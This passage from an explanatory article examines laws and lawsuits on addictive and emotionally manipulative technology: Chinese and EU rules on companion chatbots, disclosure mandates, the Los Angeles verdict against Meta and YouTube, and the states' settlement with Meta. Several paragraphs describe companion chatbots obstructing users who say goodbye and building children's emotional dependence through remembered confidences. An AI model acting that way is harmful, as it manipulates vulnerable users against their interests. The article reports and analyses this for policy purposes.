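| China's draft rules on human-like AI | Published December 2025 | Remind users after two hours; watch for signs of dependence; let users leave easily | Yes, by forbidding dependence as a design goal and the use of "emotional traps" |
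| EU KIDS Act | Proposed September 2026 | Avoid simulating relationships with minors in ways likely to make them dependent; assess risks before release | Yes, for minors |

An earlier version of the Californian bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. The final law requires companies to respond when a user mentions suicide, but it doesn't restrict techniques that keep users talking.

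The Chinese draft comes closest to addressing the behaviour described in the farewell study. It would forbid providers of emotional companionship from obstructing users who want to leave, and require them to stop when the user asks. An inspector could test this by saying goodbye to an app 200 times, as the researchers did. But the draft would also require providers to watch for dependence, which carries the same risk as a feed that tracks moods to protect its users, because a company could misuse its record of who is vulnerable.

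The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* would protect only minors. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The legal test is narrower, because companies would have to avoid only features and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The duty would cover general chatbots as well as dedicated companions.

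According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), this proposal and the Digital Fairness Act also put "addictive design" into the operative provisions of an EU legislative text for the first time.

Roeingh explains why dependence will be hard to prove. A companion chatbot might remember that a child was lonely yesterday, say that it missed her, and promise always to be there. None of these messages looks harmful alone, but over months they might lead her to rely on the chatbot instead of her friends. A company would have to predict this before releasing the product. In the four-week British trial of warmer and colder chatbots, the difference in sadness at the end of conversations grew mostly in the last week, so a short test before release could easily miss it.

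Age makes the prediction harder, since the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Roeingh also worries that the proposal doesn't mention how companies train their models, although training can produce the behaviour the proposal forbids. The omission may matter less than it seems, because a company would have to avoid the behaviour whatever caused it.

The KIDS Act would also stop a chatbot from using what a minor told it in earlier conversations, unless this was necessary for safety. Memory helps a companion seem like someone who knows the user, so the rule could weaken attachment without anyone having to define attachment. Without the safety exception, in Roeingh's example, a chatbot that forgot a child's suicidal thoughts from one evening might miss the danger the next day. But a company that keeps such memories for safety will need to stop the chatbot from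 using them to win the child's affection.

### Does it help to say "I am an AI"?

Both American laws rely heavily on disclosure. Critics object that it tells most users something they already know, since very few users of AI companions think they are talking to a person. People can also become attached without being deceived, as Tamagotchi owners did.

A reminder every three hours will also miss most conversations. People in the month-long ChatGPT trial averaged just over five minutes of use a day. The heaviest users, who may most need a break, might see the reminder, but only after three hours of talking.

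Disclosure still has some advantages. It is inexpensive and easy to check, and it may help a child or a confused adult who thinks they are talking to a person. It also leaves adults free to choose whatever companion they like.

A disclosure might work better if it told users something new, such as that the company had tested this message and found that it prolongs conversations. The farewell researchers found that curiosity was less likely to keep people talking when they suspected manipulation. No law in the table requires such a notice. An experiment could compare it with the usual "I am an AI" notice by counting how many people in each group leave the first time they say goodbye.

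### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, said she had been addicted to Facebook, Instagram and YouTube since childhood. According to 张, the court awarded $6 million in damages.

Her lawyers challenged the products' design rather than particular posts. The court heard that as a teenager she had spent up to 16 hours a day on social media. She testified that filters, beauty tools and recommended posts kept reinforcing her insecurity about her face and body. She developed body dysmorphia, a disorder in which people fixate on supposed flaws in their appearance. She then became severely depressed and was at one point suicidal. Her lawyers also produced an internal Meta document from 2015 that discussed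 using teenagers' psychological weaknesses to keep them as users.

The case combined claims of attention capture and emotional manipulation. It used the plaintiff's 16 hours a day as evidence that the products had captured her attention, and offered the filters as an explanation of how they had made her feel worse. A jury can accept both claims without deciding whether Meta intended her to feel insecure, because a plaintiff in a California negligence case has to show that the defendant's carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm, not that it was the only cause or that anyone intended the harm.

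The damages are trivial for companies of this size. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, or about $6 million every 16 minutes. The verdict matters more for the cases that might follow. Alexandra Lahav, a law professor at Cornell quoted by 张, predicted an unprecedented wave of lawsuits. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute thought that a series of similar verdicts would force companies to rethink their designs, but that there was still a long way to go.

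### The states' case against Meta

The trial of the states' case against Meta opened in federal court in Oakland, California, in August 2026. The states accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children, hiding this from the public, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. To prove deception, a state compares what a company knew with what it told people, so unlike Kaley's lawyers, it doesn't need to trace one teenager's depression to one app. Internal messages, such as those in which employees called Instagram a drug, are therefore especially useful.

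In opening statements, the states' lawyer told the jury that Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to mental health and put profit before safety. Meta said its safety practices were the best in the industry, according to Law360's *'Profits Won'*.

Meta settled before the jury reached a verdict. On 26 August, about a week into the trial, the states announced that Meta had agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reported that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had just begun to testify and that Mark Zuckerberg was expected to follow. The trial could have cost Meta up to $1.4 trillion, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Meta Agrees to $17 Billion Settlement In Social Media Addiction Lawsuit*. Even a small risk of a loss that large gives a company good reason to settle a case it expects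 to win, so the payment is weak evidence that the accusations were true.

The changes Meta agreed to make show more clearly what the states wanted. Most limit use. Children would have a "hard cap" on daily time, with pauses, and would receive no push notifications during weekday school hours. Some changes address feelings more directly, by limiting visible "like" counts, because these encourage teenagers to compare themselves with others, and by controlling material about self-harm and eating disorders. Meta also agreed to stronger age checks and better parental controls. None of these terms requires the company to stop ranking posts by predicted engagement.

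If Meta makes these changes, they could provide better evidence than the trial would have. Researchers could compare teenagers just below the age limit with those just above it to see whether the younger group sleeps more or feels better, but they would need Meta's data to do this properly.

### Is "addictive design" bad science?

The strongest objection from the companies' defenders is to the word "addiction". ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, called addictive design a "made-up category" when the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act. It objected that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder, and that the Commission had no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction. On this view, the proposal confuses addiction with attention and engagement, and a rule against "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also apply to books and television.

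ITIF is right that the main diagnostic manuals don't include social media addiction, although the World Health Organization's includes gaming disorder. It is also right that neither long use nor enjoyment proves addiction. The term "excessive" is also vague, and a company could reasonably ask how many hours count as excessive.

However, governments don't usually wait for a diagnosis before regulating. For example, they limit lorry drivers' hours without one. The proposed off switch requires no proof of addiction, and people could still read or watch for hours if they wanted to. The objection would be much stronger against a law that banned autoplay altogether.

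The plaintiffs can give a similar answer in court. Kaley sought damages for body dysmorphia and depression, which doctors do diagnose, so the jury didn't have to recognise a new disorder, but it did have to accept that the apps had helped to cause her conditions. Causation is the harder scientific question, since depression may be part of the reason a girl spends 16 hours a day online. The small average benefits of giving up Facebook or Instagram don't settle whether she was severely harmed.

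### Are feeds products or editors?

Critics of the verdict also argue that it treats editorial choices as product defects. A reader who becomes anxious can't sue a newspaper over which stories its editor put on the front page. If ranking posts is the same kind of choice, the US Constitution's protection of free speech should cover it. A federal law, Section 230, also generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Punishing a platform for recommending upsetting posts could bypass both protections.

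The plaintiffs answer that they are suing over the design of the platforms, not the speech on them. Endless scrolling works the same way whatever the posts are about, and a notification at midnight wakes a child whatever it says. This argument is convincing for some of the features in Kaley's case. A beauty filter, for example, is a tool the company made, not something another user said. Recommendations are harder to separate from speech, because she complained that the recommended posts made her insecure about her body. If the software had recommended gardening videos for the same 16 hours, she might have had a claim about lost sleep, but a weaker one about body dysmorphia.

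The US Supreme Court has not decided whether ranking posts solely by users' behaviour counts as expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as expression, but said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms respond "solely to how users act online". A ranking formula based only on predicted clicks and viewing time would come close to that description, whereas one that also demotes insults or misinformation looks more like editing. A company that ranks posts purely for engagement may therefore have the weakest claim to be making an editorial choice.
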